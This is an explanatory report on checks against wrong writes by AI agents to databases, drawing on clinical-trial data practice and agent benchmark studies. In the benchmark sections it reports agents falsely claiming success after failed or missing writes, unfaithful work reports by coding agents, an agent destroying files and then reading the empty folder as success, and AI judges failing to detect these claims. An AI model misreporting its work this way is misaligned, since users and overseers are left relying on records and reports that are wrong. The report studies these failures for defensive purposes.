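# Verification safeguards before AI agents write to persistent records

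## Agents, records and the checks used in clinical trials

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a mailbox, running a program or changing a row in a database. Organisations now use agents to enter and change data in stock records, ledgers and patient files. A write creates, changes or deletes a stored value. A persistent record is stored data that remains after the agent's task ends and that other people and programs later read and act on. If an agent drafts a bad email, the person who asked for it can read the draft, but most people who rely on a stock database did not see the numbers entered and cannot tell a wrong one by looking at it.

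Verification safeguards are checks that prevent wrong writes or catch them before anyone acts on them. Few of these checks are new. Clinical trial staff have for decades copied data by hand from charts to forms to databases, and researchers have counted the errors and tested the checks used against them.

### One write, step by step

In the running example, which is invented, a hospital storeroom receives a delivery of a drug. The delivery note lists 12 boxes of 10 vials. The storeroom counts its stock in vials, so the correct entry is 120, but an agent reads the note and records 12 vials.

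The note is the source, meaning the original document, measurement or message from which someone takes a recorded value. The model receives it as text or an image and has to work out the value to record. Copying isn't enough here, because the number 120 may not appear on the note. The agent has to recognize that the database records the quantity in vials, find both numbers and multiply them. In the example, it takes the first number and doesn't multiply.

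So far nothing in the storeroom's data has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, explains that a model cannot execute a tool by itself. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments. For most tools, the customer's application then reads the arguments, performs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which continues or finishes. The storeroom agent's request might name a tool for recording deliveries and give the drug's code and the quantity 12. A schema, the description of the inputs that a tool accepts, can require the quantity to be a whole number, and 12 meets that requirement.

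The application passes the change to the database, which commits it, making the write take effect and become visible to other users of the data. The model then receives a message that the operation succeeded. This message correctly confirms that the database stored 12, but doesn't show whether 12 matches the note.

This division of labour matters for verification because, between the request and the commit, the organisation's own code can test the value, hold it for inspection or refuse it.

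Some tools have labels that help to decide which requests deserve such attention. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets suppliers mark a tool as read-only, as additive or destructive, and as safe or unsafe to call twice with the same arguments. In the storeroom, a tool that adds a line for each delivery is additive, while one that overwrites the stock count is destructive because it erases the old figure. If the agent repeats an additive call after a lost connection, it may record the same delivery twice. By default, the standard treats an unlabelled tool as able to change and destroy data, and as unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Even an accurate label describes only the tool, not the value that passes through it.

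After the commit, other people and programs read the record. A pharmacist looks up the stock, a reordering program compares it with a minimum, and an accountant matches it to an invoice. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, the Columbia University computer scientist Kostis Kaffes treats an agent's database edit as a real-world change, like an email or a card payment, and warns that hours or days may pass before anyone notices a mistake. He advises organisations to track what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on it next. Tracking who relied on it is probably the hardest, since a log of changes does not show who has read a value.

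### The path of a value through a clinical trial

A trial value also moves from a source to a place where others rely on it, but through more steps. When a nurse measures a participant's blood pressure and writes the reading in the chart, the chart is a source record. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard for running trials, defines source records as original documents or data, or certified copies of them, in any medium. Earlier versions used the term "source documents" (ACRP, *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison*, 2025), and many people in the field still do.

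Staff at the clinic, the trial's "site", then pick out the values that the study needs and enter them on a case report form. Researchers call this step abstraction. The form has a field for each item that the site must report to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Abstraction takes some judgement because a chart may hold three blood pressure readings from one morning when the form has room for only one.

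A paper form goes on to a data centre, where clerks type it into the database. With electronic data capture, site staff type the values into the trial's database themselves, often through a web page, and one round of copying can disappear. That is a gain, because every step that transcribes or transfers data can introduce an error, as *Measuring Data Quality* (2024) points out. (It is a chapter of the profession's handbook of good practice, with a text that dates from 2008.)

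Double entry guards against typing errors. In the strict version, two people type the same form independently and a third resolves the differences. *Data Entry Processes* (2024), another chapter of the handbook, also lists looser versions. In one, the second typist is warned of a mismatch and decides alone which value to keep. In another, the second typist sees the first typist's value while resolving the mismatch. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines double entry as the strict version, and the term has that meaning here.

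Edit checks are programmed rules that run as someone enters data, or later on whole batches of data. For example, a blood pressure must lie within a set range, a discharge cannot precede an admission, and a required field cannot be empty. When a value breaks a rule, the system or a data manager sends the site a written question, called a query, and the site either corrects the value or explains why it should stand. Under the guideline, the sponsor's staff should change a site's data only with a justification, a record of the change and the advance agreement of the investigator, who is responsible for the trial at that site.

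Corrections leave the old value visible. The University of Arizona's *Correcting Errors in Source Documents* (2026) tells staff to draw a single line through a wrong entry on paper, write the right value beside it, and add their initials and the date, with a reason if it isn't obvious. In electronic systems, an audit trail serves this purpose by automatically logging who changed what and when. The guidance also tells staff not to change the record until they are certain of the correct information. An agent that changes a suspicious value without checking the source breaks that rule and adds another unverified write.

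In source data verification (SDV), a monitor who takes no part in the trial's clinical work at that site compares the reported values with the source records. Under the current guideline, monitors may check samples, provided that the samples cover the data most critical to the trial. In many electronic systems, according to *Data Entry Processes*, any change to the data on a verified page cancels the verification, and the monitor has to repeat it.

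*Database Closure* (2024) describes the final step, the database lock. Staff resolve open queries, review the output of the edit checks, audit the data and document the error rate before removing everyone's ability to edit. Statisticians then analyse the locked data. The chapter discourages unlocking except to correct errors in safety or efficacy data that might affect the trial's conclusions; staff can note lesser errors in a log or in the study report. The handbook's publisher, the Society for Clinical Data Management (SCDM), is revising these details and opened a new chapter on database locking to public review until March 20, 2026.

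| Check | What it compares | Place on the trial's path | Storeroom counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Two typed copies of one form | Between paper form and database | Two agents read the delivery note separately |
| Edit check | A value with a rule or with other stored values | At entry, or in batches afterwards | A program tests the quantity against a range or against the order |
| SDV | The reported value with the source record | After entry, before the lock | A person or a second program compares the stock entry with the note |

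Double entry cannot reveal a mistake in abstraction, because two typists who correctly copy a wrong form will agree with each other. Source data verification (SDV) can, but only where the source is right. If the supplier packed 11 boxes but printed 12 on the delivery note, a record of 12 will match the note. A range rule stops the storeroom's entry of 12 only if 12 vials would be an implausible delivery.

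The two settings also differ in timing. Investigators and safety committees use some trial data early, but staff have until the database lock to find a wrong value before the final analysis. The storeroom has no such lock, and its reordering program can read the 12 a second after the commit.

### Why trials came to measure their errors

Clerks copy numbers in every large organisation, but the literature on how often they make mistakes grew out of clinical trials, partly because a trial exists to support a conclusion. The US Institute of Medicine defined quality data as data that support the same conclusions as error-free data would. Judging whether a database meets that standard requires some idea of how many errors it contains.

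Regulation also encouraged measurement, though indirectly. Inspectors examine trial records, but US federal rules set no maximum error rate, according to *Measuring Data Quality*. Each organisation therefore has to choose its own limit and method, and it has to measure its error rate to know whether it meets that limit. The chapter mentions 50 errors per 10,000 fields as a popular overall limit, with 0 to 10 for critical variables and 20 to 100 for the others.

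Keeping source records matters at least as much. Garza and colleagues observe that calling a value wrong requires a gold standard, which is a reference value that there is reason to trust. Without one, a researcher who finds two different values can count a discrepancy but cannot tell which value is wrong, and two records that agree may both be wrong. Trial sites have to keep their source records and open them to monitors and inspectors, so any later study of errors has something to check the data against. A storeroom that throws away its delivery notes loses that source, although for a while someone can still check the stock record by counting the vials.

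### Error rate, catch rate and residual error rate

The error rate is the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected. Trial staff often give it per 10,000 fields, where each field holds a single value, so 1% becomes 100 per 10,000. *Measuring Data Quality* shows why raw error counts mislead. An inspection finds 10 errors in 100 fields of demographic data and 20 in 400 fields of vital signs. The vital signs have twice as many errors but half the error rate, 500 per 10,000 compared with 1,000.

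An error rate can also mislead because of which fields are counted. In another of the chapter's examples, two firms inspect the same database and find the same 10 errors. One firm includes the fields that the system fills in by default and counts 100,000 fields; the other leaves them out, counts 50,000 and reports an error rate twice as high. Agents' error rates can be understated in the same way, since software often adds timestamps and user names that the agent had no chance to get wrong. Missing records don't affect the error rate at all, because if the agent never enters the delivery, there is no field to inspect.

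Judging a check requires two more numbers. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of wrong writes that the check stops. The false alarm rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of correct writes that it stops or questions. Garza and colleagues note that, unlike a bare error rate, such measures do not depend on how common errors are.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 writes, 100 of them wrong, and a check has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The check stops 80 wrong writes and 198 correct ones. If a reviewer corrects the 80 and releases the 198, 20 wrong values remain, so the residual error rate is 0.2%. As long as the reviewer handles every alarm correctly, the residual error rate is *p*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the error rate before the check and *c* is the catch rate.

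The reviewer in this example sees 278 alarms, and 29% of them are real. If the agent improves until only 10 writes in 10,000 are wrong, the same check stops 8 wrong writes and about 200 correct ones, so fewer than 4% of the alarms are real. The catch rate and false alarm rate are unchanged, but the reviewer's job is much more tedious and the check stops only a tenth as many wrong writes.

### Rates per field, per record and per task

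An agent's error rate can vary greatly depending on whether errors are counted per field, per record or per task. If each field is wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then a record with *n* fields contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1% per field, about 18% of 20-field records contain an error. If the agent's task is to enter ten such records, or 200 fields, about 87% of tasks contain an error.

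Errors are rarely fully independent. An agent that confuses boxes with vials may do so on every line of a delivery note, and when errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer records. At an error rate of 1% per field, the share of 20-field records with an error ranges from 1%, if every bad record is wrong in all its fields, to 20%, if no record has more than one error.

Trial researchers usually count errors per field, whereas tests of agents tend to score whole tasks, so their error rates cannot be compared directly. If each task fills 20 fields and errors are independent, an agent that fails 10% of its tasks gets about 53 fields wrong per 10,000, which is close to the rate of a data centre with 50 errors per 10,000 fields. The conversion is crude, because an agent can also fail a task by writing nothing. None of these rates accounts for the consequences of an error.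 The storeroom's delivery record might have 19 correct fields and an error in the quantity, which is the field the reordering program reads.

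## How agents write wrong records, and how often

The storeroom agent's entry of 12 vials came from a misread delivery note. Agents also put correct values in the wrong place, store them in the wrong form, enter them twice or never enter them. The choice of check depends on the cause. Someone who compares each stock entry with the delivery note will catch the 12, but may pass two identical entries of 120, because each matches the note.

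### Six kinds of wrong write

An agent can misread its source. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft structured records about 111 research papers, then checked the records against the papers. In one record, the values came from a sentence about a different dataset. An agent can also read every value correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. In *OfficePrism*, a set of test tasks for office agents, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027) describe an agent that had to file an alert naming employees whose contracts expired before December 31, 2025. It retrieved the right dates but left out an employee whose contract expired on October 29, because it treated that date as later than December 31.

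Sometimes the data an agent receives is already incomplete. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological databases and research tools that agents query through a platform called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 failures in which a query appeared to succeed but the result was incomplete or misleading. At least 77 arose in the tools' programming interfaces or in the software that connects the tools to the agent. For example, an interface might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records without a warning. An agent that then records a total of 1,000 writes a wrong record, even though it copied the result correctly. The audit doesn't show how common such failures are, because the team deliberately tested suspected weak points.

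The right content can end up in the wrong record or field. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." It had sent the changes to the main project, but they belonged to a proposal in a contributor's separate copy. The equivalent mistake in a database is updating the wrong one of two similarly named records.

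A value can also have the wrong type or format. In another case from Liu and colleagues, a user asked an agent to turn off an email auto-reply. The agent picked the correct account and tool, but sent the text "False" instead of the Boolean (yes-or-no) value false. Software often treats any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent quoted the stored value and the time of the update as evidence of success. Other format errors are easier to notice because the write fails. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical AI model, names rejected writes as the base model's main failure in a test on health records. The model often identified the right clinical action but left out a required field or used a wrong code.

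Duplicates arise when an agent repeats a write that has already taken effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes runs logged in AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, in which an agent called the function for placing a shopping order two or three times in a row. The paper does not report how many of these calls succeeded, but each successful call would have created another order.

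Agents sometimes fail to write a record they should have written. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated health records, includes a case in which an agent listed an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan for a patient but never created the order. A doctor who read the plan could reasonably assume that the referral was under way.

False success occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the stored data show that it is not. In Advani's example, an airline agent tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. The error is in the report, so false success can accompany any of the other five errors. The auto-reply case, for example, was both a wrong type and a false success.

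*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts duplicated actions and false reports of success in one category, because in both the agent has lost track of what has already happened. The collection can't show how common either error is, since the researchers inserted most of the errors into synthetic logs.

### How often a task leaves the data wrong

Liu and colleagues tested agents in a simulated company with 75 employees. The 420 tasks, written in Chinese, covered seven business functions, including finance, human resources and procurement. After each task, a program compared the agent's database with one produced by a reference solution, and a language model judged any free text. The team ran 124 configurations, each combining a model, a harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) and a way of presenting the tools. The 14 models included Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude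 Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

In the median configuration, the database was correct after 82.6% of tasks, and the range was 73.6% to 94.5%. When the agent's answer also had to be correct, the median fell to 67.9%, and the best configuration, which used Kimi K3, reached 76.4%. Some tasks only ask for information, so an agent can pass the database test on them by changing nothing. The failure rate on tasks that require a write is therefore probably higher than the overall 17.4%.

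The harness had a large effect on scores. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model in five harnesses, with the tools presented the same way, the best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 percentage points. So a model's published score is a poor guide to how many errors it will make in an organisation's own software.

One configuration of Kimi K3 failed 101 tasks, and the team sorted these failures by cause. Among the database failures, 60% involved the wrong record or a wrong value, 28% were missing writes and 11% were redundant or duplicate writes.

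Missing writes look much more common in *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 40 tasks in working calendar, email, notes and reminder apps. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-Plus. A program scored the final state of the apps and files out of 100, and a first score above 60 counted as a pass. Pass rates ranged from 35% for MiniMax M2.7 to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7.

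Liang and colleagues report that 95.4% of the runs that did not pass had a missing, incomplete or misdirected write. Invalid formats, such as a missing field or a wrong filename, appeared in 75.0%. In 69.7%, the agent had trouble reconciling its sources, for example when two of them conflicted or used different time zones. The seven categories they report overlap and add up to 445%, so the average failed run had more than four kinds of fault.

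The 95.4% figure also includes writes to the wrong place, which Liu and colleagues group with wrong values. In their study, wrong and missing writes together make up 88% of database failures, so the two studies' results differ less than they first appear to.

Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when a benchmark doesn't check the stored data. They changed the tasks so that agents described their updates in text instead of making them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 59.8 to 66.7, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.7 to 64.6. Most of the difference came from 7 of the 80 comparisons, in which the original run had failed during execution and the text version scored an average of 77 points higher.

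### False success

Advani's study is the most detailed account of how often agents claim success after failing. Its main data come from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. A program then checks whether the final data match the correct result. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3.5.

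The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for certain phrases. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" counted as false success, those with phrases such as "I cannot" counted as honest failure, and those with both or neither counted as ambiguous. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | Ambiguous, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
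|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 6% |

The last column follows from Advani's counts. For airline and retail, Advani's text gives a range of 44–52% in one place and 45–48% in another.

The low figure for telecom is the most interesting result for designing a check. Only the agent can change the data in the airline and retail tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage or expose a false claim. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and produced just 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and agents failed only 11% of them, compared with 22% in each of the other domains. A proper test would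 run the same tasks with and without the customer's access.

False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In the AppWorld data, false success can be measured without interpreting the agent's wording, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs never reported failure, so Advani left them out. In the other two, agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, or 75.8%. The rate was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Typically, the agents read data repeatedly, changed nothing and declared the task complete. This is good evidence that false success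 is not just an artifact of how Advani classified messages. However, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current agents falsely claim success.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports that coding agents had given to software developers during real work, and compared the claims with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They also examined a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. This set leaves out claims that nobody noticed, so the percentage may not hold for false or unsupported claims in general.

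Such a claim can enter a persistent record. In one session, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14. After the user questioned the number, the agent counted again, found ten and corrected a status file. Agents that later resume a project rely on such files to learn what earlier agents did.

### Whether AI judges notice

If an agent's report is unreliable, a second model could read the log and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, using five prompts. The results are AUROC scores, which here measure the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

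On tau2-bench, the best judge scored 0.64, and giving it the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not the task had succeeded. On AppWorld, where they had to tell false successes from honest failures, the best score was 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 there after a reminder that read-only calls cannot change data.

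A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in the logs, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks not used in its training. When limited to flagging 10% of runs for review, it found 72% of false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. It detects the wording agents use when they are wrong in one kind of work, and it has no access to the stored data.

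More recent results for AI judges are better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a coding agent's report against the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when it was simply prompted to say whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Coding logs may contain better evidence than customer-service conversations, so this study and Advani's are not directly comparable. But Advani's scores come from older models and don't establish a limit on what AI judges can do.

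### Health, customer and stock records

MedAgentBench, a common test for health care agents, has 300 physician-written tasks, some of which require the agent to record a measurement or order a treatment. But it never saves what the agent writes. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), the benchmark only checks that the request is in a readable format and then reports that the write succeeded. In 1,000 runs, agents submitted 189 orders for services, and the database contained none of them afterwards. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same environment, so it evaluates proposed orders rather than saved ones.

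A test like this can check whether an agent chose the right drug and dose, but not whether the database stored them correctly. If the agent looked up its order to verify it, the order would be missing.

Scores on MedAgentBench are nonetheless high. *Cura 1T*, whose evaluation used a running health-record server, reports that the model's success rate rose from 84.7% to 97.3% over several rounds of improvement. Much of this work used synthetic examples of the kinds of write that had failed, though one round also corrected an error in the test configuration. The released model, which also had to maintain its performance on other tests, scored 94.0%, compared with 93.7% for the best general-purpose model. So format errors seem fairly easy to train away, at least in a familiar system.

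The airline and retail tasks in tau2-bench offer the clearest evidence on customer records; agents failed in about 22% of runs. There is less evidence on stock records. The procurement tasks in OfficePrism come closest, since they involve suppliers and orders, but they do not test anything like the storeroom's count of vials.

### From failed tasks to errors per field

False success can make up a larger share of failures even as errors become rarer, so a figure such as "false success made up 45% of failures" doesn't measure how often an agent makes false claims. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and falsely claims success in 50 of them. An improved version fails 20 of the 1,000 and falsely claims success in 15. False success has risen from 50% to 75% of failures, although the number of false claims has fallen by more than two thirds.

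The breakdown in STAGE-Claw has the same problem. If 95.4% of a model's failed runs include a faulty write, those runs make up 19% of all runs for a model that fails 20% of its tasks, and 62% for a model that fails 65%.

Advani's counts allow an estimate of what share of agents' success claims are false. On tau2-bench, agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs and actually succeeded in 8,146, so at least 7% of the claims were false, even if every successful run ended with one. In the two AppWorld designs, agents reported success 2,014 times, and 71% of those reports were false.

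The precision and recall of Yang and colleagues' detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims they used to test it, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful. This rate applies to statements about work, and a record can be correct even when the statement accompanying it is false.

None of these figures is an error rate per write, and the rate implied by a task failure rate depends on how many fields each task fills. If errors are independent, a task failure rate of 17.4% corresponds to errors in 1.9% of fields when each task fills 10 fields, and 0.5% when each fills 40.

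Nong and colleagues checked 372 values in 31 of the records their language model had drafted and found 19 errors, a rate of 5.1% per field. That is about 510 errors per 10,000 fields, ten times the commonly used limit of 50 for clinical trial databases. The researchers had already screened these records for conflicts and reviewed the flagged values, so the original drafts may have contained more errors.

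All 19 errors were in the same field, which recorded whether people or AI had written the code in a dataset. The software had filled in "mixed" by default, when the right answer was "human" in 15 cases and "AI-generated" in four. The field was wrong in 61% of the records. The check found no errors in about 340 values from other fields, but the true error rate there could still be as high as 0.9%, even if errors were independent. The 5.1% average therefore doesn't represent the error rate in that field or in the others.

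The errors affected 61% of records because no record had more than one. Independent errors at the same 5.1% rate, with 12 values per record, would have affected about 47%. But a single correction to the default could prevent all 19 errors, which would not be true if they were separate misreadings.

This is a small sample from one research project, and the task was to summarise papers. None of these studies reports a per-field error rate for agents that update stock counts, ledgers or patient files, or breaks such a rate down into misread sources, wrong fields and wrong formats. They also don't report the rate of duplicate or missing entries per expected write. An organisation that wants these numbers for its own agents has to sample the committed values and compare them with their sources. It also has to start from the sources to find entries that the agent never made.

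## How one wrong record produces others

Suppose the storeroom's database correctly showed 30 vials before the delivery. The agent then entered 12 new vials instead of 120, so the database now shows 42 when the storeroom holds 150. This counts as one wrong value in an error rate, but by the next morning several other records may also be wrong, even if every person and program that used the number used it correctly.

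### Where the storeroom's error goes

Values calculated from the balance go wrong first. A report divides the balance of 42 vials by the usual consumption of 10 a day and shows 4.2 days of stock, when the storeroom has enough for 15. The hospital's accounts multiply 42 by the price of a vial and undervalue the stock. Figures that a program recalculates on request will be right once someone corrects the delivery entry, but a saved figure, such as a month-end valuation, stays wrong.

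Tomorrow's balance will be wrong too. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, give the rule that many automated stock systems follow:

recorded stock tomorrow = recorded stock today + units received − units sold

This rule does not use the actual number of vials on the shelf. If the record is 108 vials too low today, it will still be 108 too low next month, even if staff enter every later delivery and withdrawal correctly. Only a count of the vials or a correction to the original entry removes the error.

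The reordering program then automatically orders another 120 vials because 42 is below its minimum of 60. The purchase order accurately describes a purchase that nobody needed, and some of the vials may expire before anyone uses them.

An overstated count can stop reordering altogether. If the agent had entered 1,200 vials, the record would be 1,080 too high, and the database would still show 1,080 when the last vial left the shelf. Nobody can take a vial from an empty shelf, so the figure would never fall to the reorder level of 60, and the program would never reorder. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. In general, a single overstatement causes a freeze if it is larger than the reorder level, while a smaller one only makes the order late.

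Copying spreads the error to other systems. The storeroom's database might send its balance every night to the hospital's purchasing department and to a supplier that forecasts demand. Correcting the original doesn't correct these copies unless the correction is sent to them too. Copying can also be very fast. In Google's cloud outage of June 12, 2025, a policy record with unintended blank fields spread to databases around the world within seconds, and the program that read it in each region crashed repeatedly, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). The report doesn't attribute the record to an agent, but an agent's write to the same table would have spread just as quickly.

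People also act on the number. A pharmacist who sees 42 vials may ration the drug or advise doctors to prescribe something else, and those decisions enter patients' charts. An accountant who finds an invoice for 120 vials and a receipt for 12 may withhold payment. This is probably the best chance to discover the mistake, because the invoice doesn't come from the agent. But if the accountant trusts the receipt and the supplier issues a credit note without checking, the error enters the supplier's books too.

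In patient records, copying can also make an error look better supported than it is. Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one and editing it. Suppose an agent files a penicillin allergy under the wrong patient, and four doctors copy it into their notes. The chart now mentions the allergy five times, with different dates and signatures, but all five mentions come from one mistaken write. Someone who removes the allergy from the allergy list may leave the notes unchanged. If the patient joins a clinical trial, a monitor who checks the trial's data against the chart won't catch the error, because both contain it.

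Other agents may treat the error as fact. An agent that reviews the storeroom's stock levels each month could see a low balance and an extra order, conclude that consumption has risen, and raise the minimum from 60 vials to 120. The new minimum would remain wrong even after someone counted the vials and corrected the balance. An agent with access only to the database can't notice the full shelves, as a storeroom worker might have.

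An agent can also build on its own mistake within a single task. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* a 2025 case in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When it listed the original folder and found it empty, it took this as evidence that the move had succeeded.

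This route matters more when one agent does several jobs. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Andon Labs, which tests AI in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco and gave its agent, Luna, complete control over hiring, stocking, ordering and design. The company called the shop an experiment. In a business run this way, the agent that records a stock figure may also use it to place the next order, with no colleague to question the number.

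### What wrong stock records do in shops

Retailers have counted their stock against their databases for decades, so there is good evidence on what happens when a stock record is wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% did not match the shelves. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) examined about 24,000 products in 11 British supermarkets and also found errors in about 65% of the records. Most of these errors were small, with a median of 3 units where the record was too high and 4 where it was too low.

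These percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would enter a wrong quantity. Theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and checkout mistakes cause many of the discrepancies, and a small error in a running balance persists until the next count. The studies are more useful as evidence of what a wrong record causes, because a stolen unit and an overstated delivery both leave the record too high, and a reordering program responds to both in the same way.

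Kang and Gershwin simulated a year of sales for a product with an average demand of 10 units a day. The program ordered 50 units whenever the stock on hand and on order fell to 41 or less, and each order took three days to arrive. With accurate records, the shop failed to meet 0.5% of demand. They then let stock disappear unrecorded at an average rate of one unit every ten days, or 1% of demand. Unmet demand rose to 17%, or about 620 lost sales from about 37 missing units. When unrecorded losses reached 2.4% of demand, the shop lost more than half of all sales.

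Faster deliveries made the problem worse, because a shop that can restock quickly keeps less spare stock to absorb an error. With instant delivery and losses again at 1%, ordering froze after an average of 95 days and the shop lost three quarters of its potential sales. With two-day delivery, ordering froze after 349 days. A shop that counts its stock once a year would catch a freeze that began on day 349 soon after it started, but one that began on day 95 could last nine months.

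The simulation assumes that nobody notices the empty shelf, so it probably overstates the loss in a well-run shop. Field evidence suggests a smaller but still substantial effect. Rekik and colleagues compared two similar city-centre stores and estimated that a full stock count raised sales by about 11% over the next two months. The estimate is based on only one pair of stores, and the counting team also tidied the shop and put misplaced products back, which could have raised sales even without any change to the database. However, the whole increase came from products whose records had been too high, as one would expect if correcting the records had restarted stalled orders. An earlier industry study, ECR Community's *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, found that sales rose by 4–8% after corrections.

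Retail Today's *New Report Demonstrates the Importance of Inventory Record Accuracy* describes research in which stock records began to deteriorate directly after a count. Corrections can also introduce errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, where the procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused around 80% of them. An agent asked to correct a storeroom's stock records could repeat this on a larger scale. However, Cardiff University (2026) reports that a study of more than 1.3 million stock-audit observations from six grocers found that many errors were predictable, so staff could count the products whose records are most likely to be wrong before the errors do much harm.

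### A simple model of the spread

Suppose each wrong record produces an average of *m* new wrong records in the next round, where a round might be a nightly run of the hospital's programs. The original error produces *m* others, these produce *m*² and so on. After *k* rounds, the total number of wrong records is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k*

Suppose an agent writes one wrong record, and each wrong record produces *m* more in the next round, on average. If *m* is 0.5, the average total, including the first record, approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If *m* is 1.5, the average total is about 21 after five rounds and 171 after ten.

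| New errors per wrong record (*m*) | Total after 2 rounds | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 20.8 | 171 |

In a saved history of daily stock balances, *m* = 1, because each day's wrong balance produces one more the next day. The delivery entry may have a much higher *m* at first, since it can make the balance, the valuation, the days of supply and the purchase order wrong in a single night.

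In the table, finding the error after five rounds instead of ten prevents almost none of the wrong records when *m* is 0.5, but it prevents 88% of them when *m* is 1.5. Halving the agent's own error rate halves the expected total in every row. An early check can therefore prevent more errors than a large improvement in the agent when many programs read and copy the data. Finding a mistake a week sooner makes little difference in a note that hardly anyone reads.

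In the model, each wrong record produces new errors for only one round. This is optimistic, because the reordering program reads the stock balance every day. If every wrong record keeps producing *m* others in each round, the total after *k* rounds is (1 + *m*)^*k*. At *m* = 0.5, that is about 8 wrong records after five rounds and 58 after ten, and the total is no longer limited to 2.

In other respects the model is too pessimistic. A hospital has a limited number of records that depend on one delivery, so growth must eventually slow. Someone may also notice an odd result, which becomes more likely as wrong records accumulate. The model counts all errors equally, although a wrong dose matters more than a wrong valuation. The retail studies measured discrepancies and lost sales, not new errors per wrong record, so they don't provide a value for *m*. An organisation could estimate its own value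 by taking a few known errors and tracing every record that depended on them.

### DELEGATE-52: a file edited again and again

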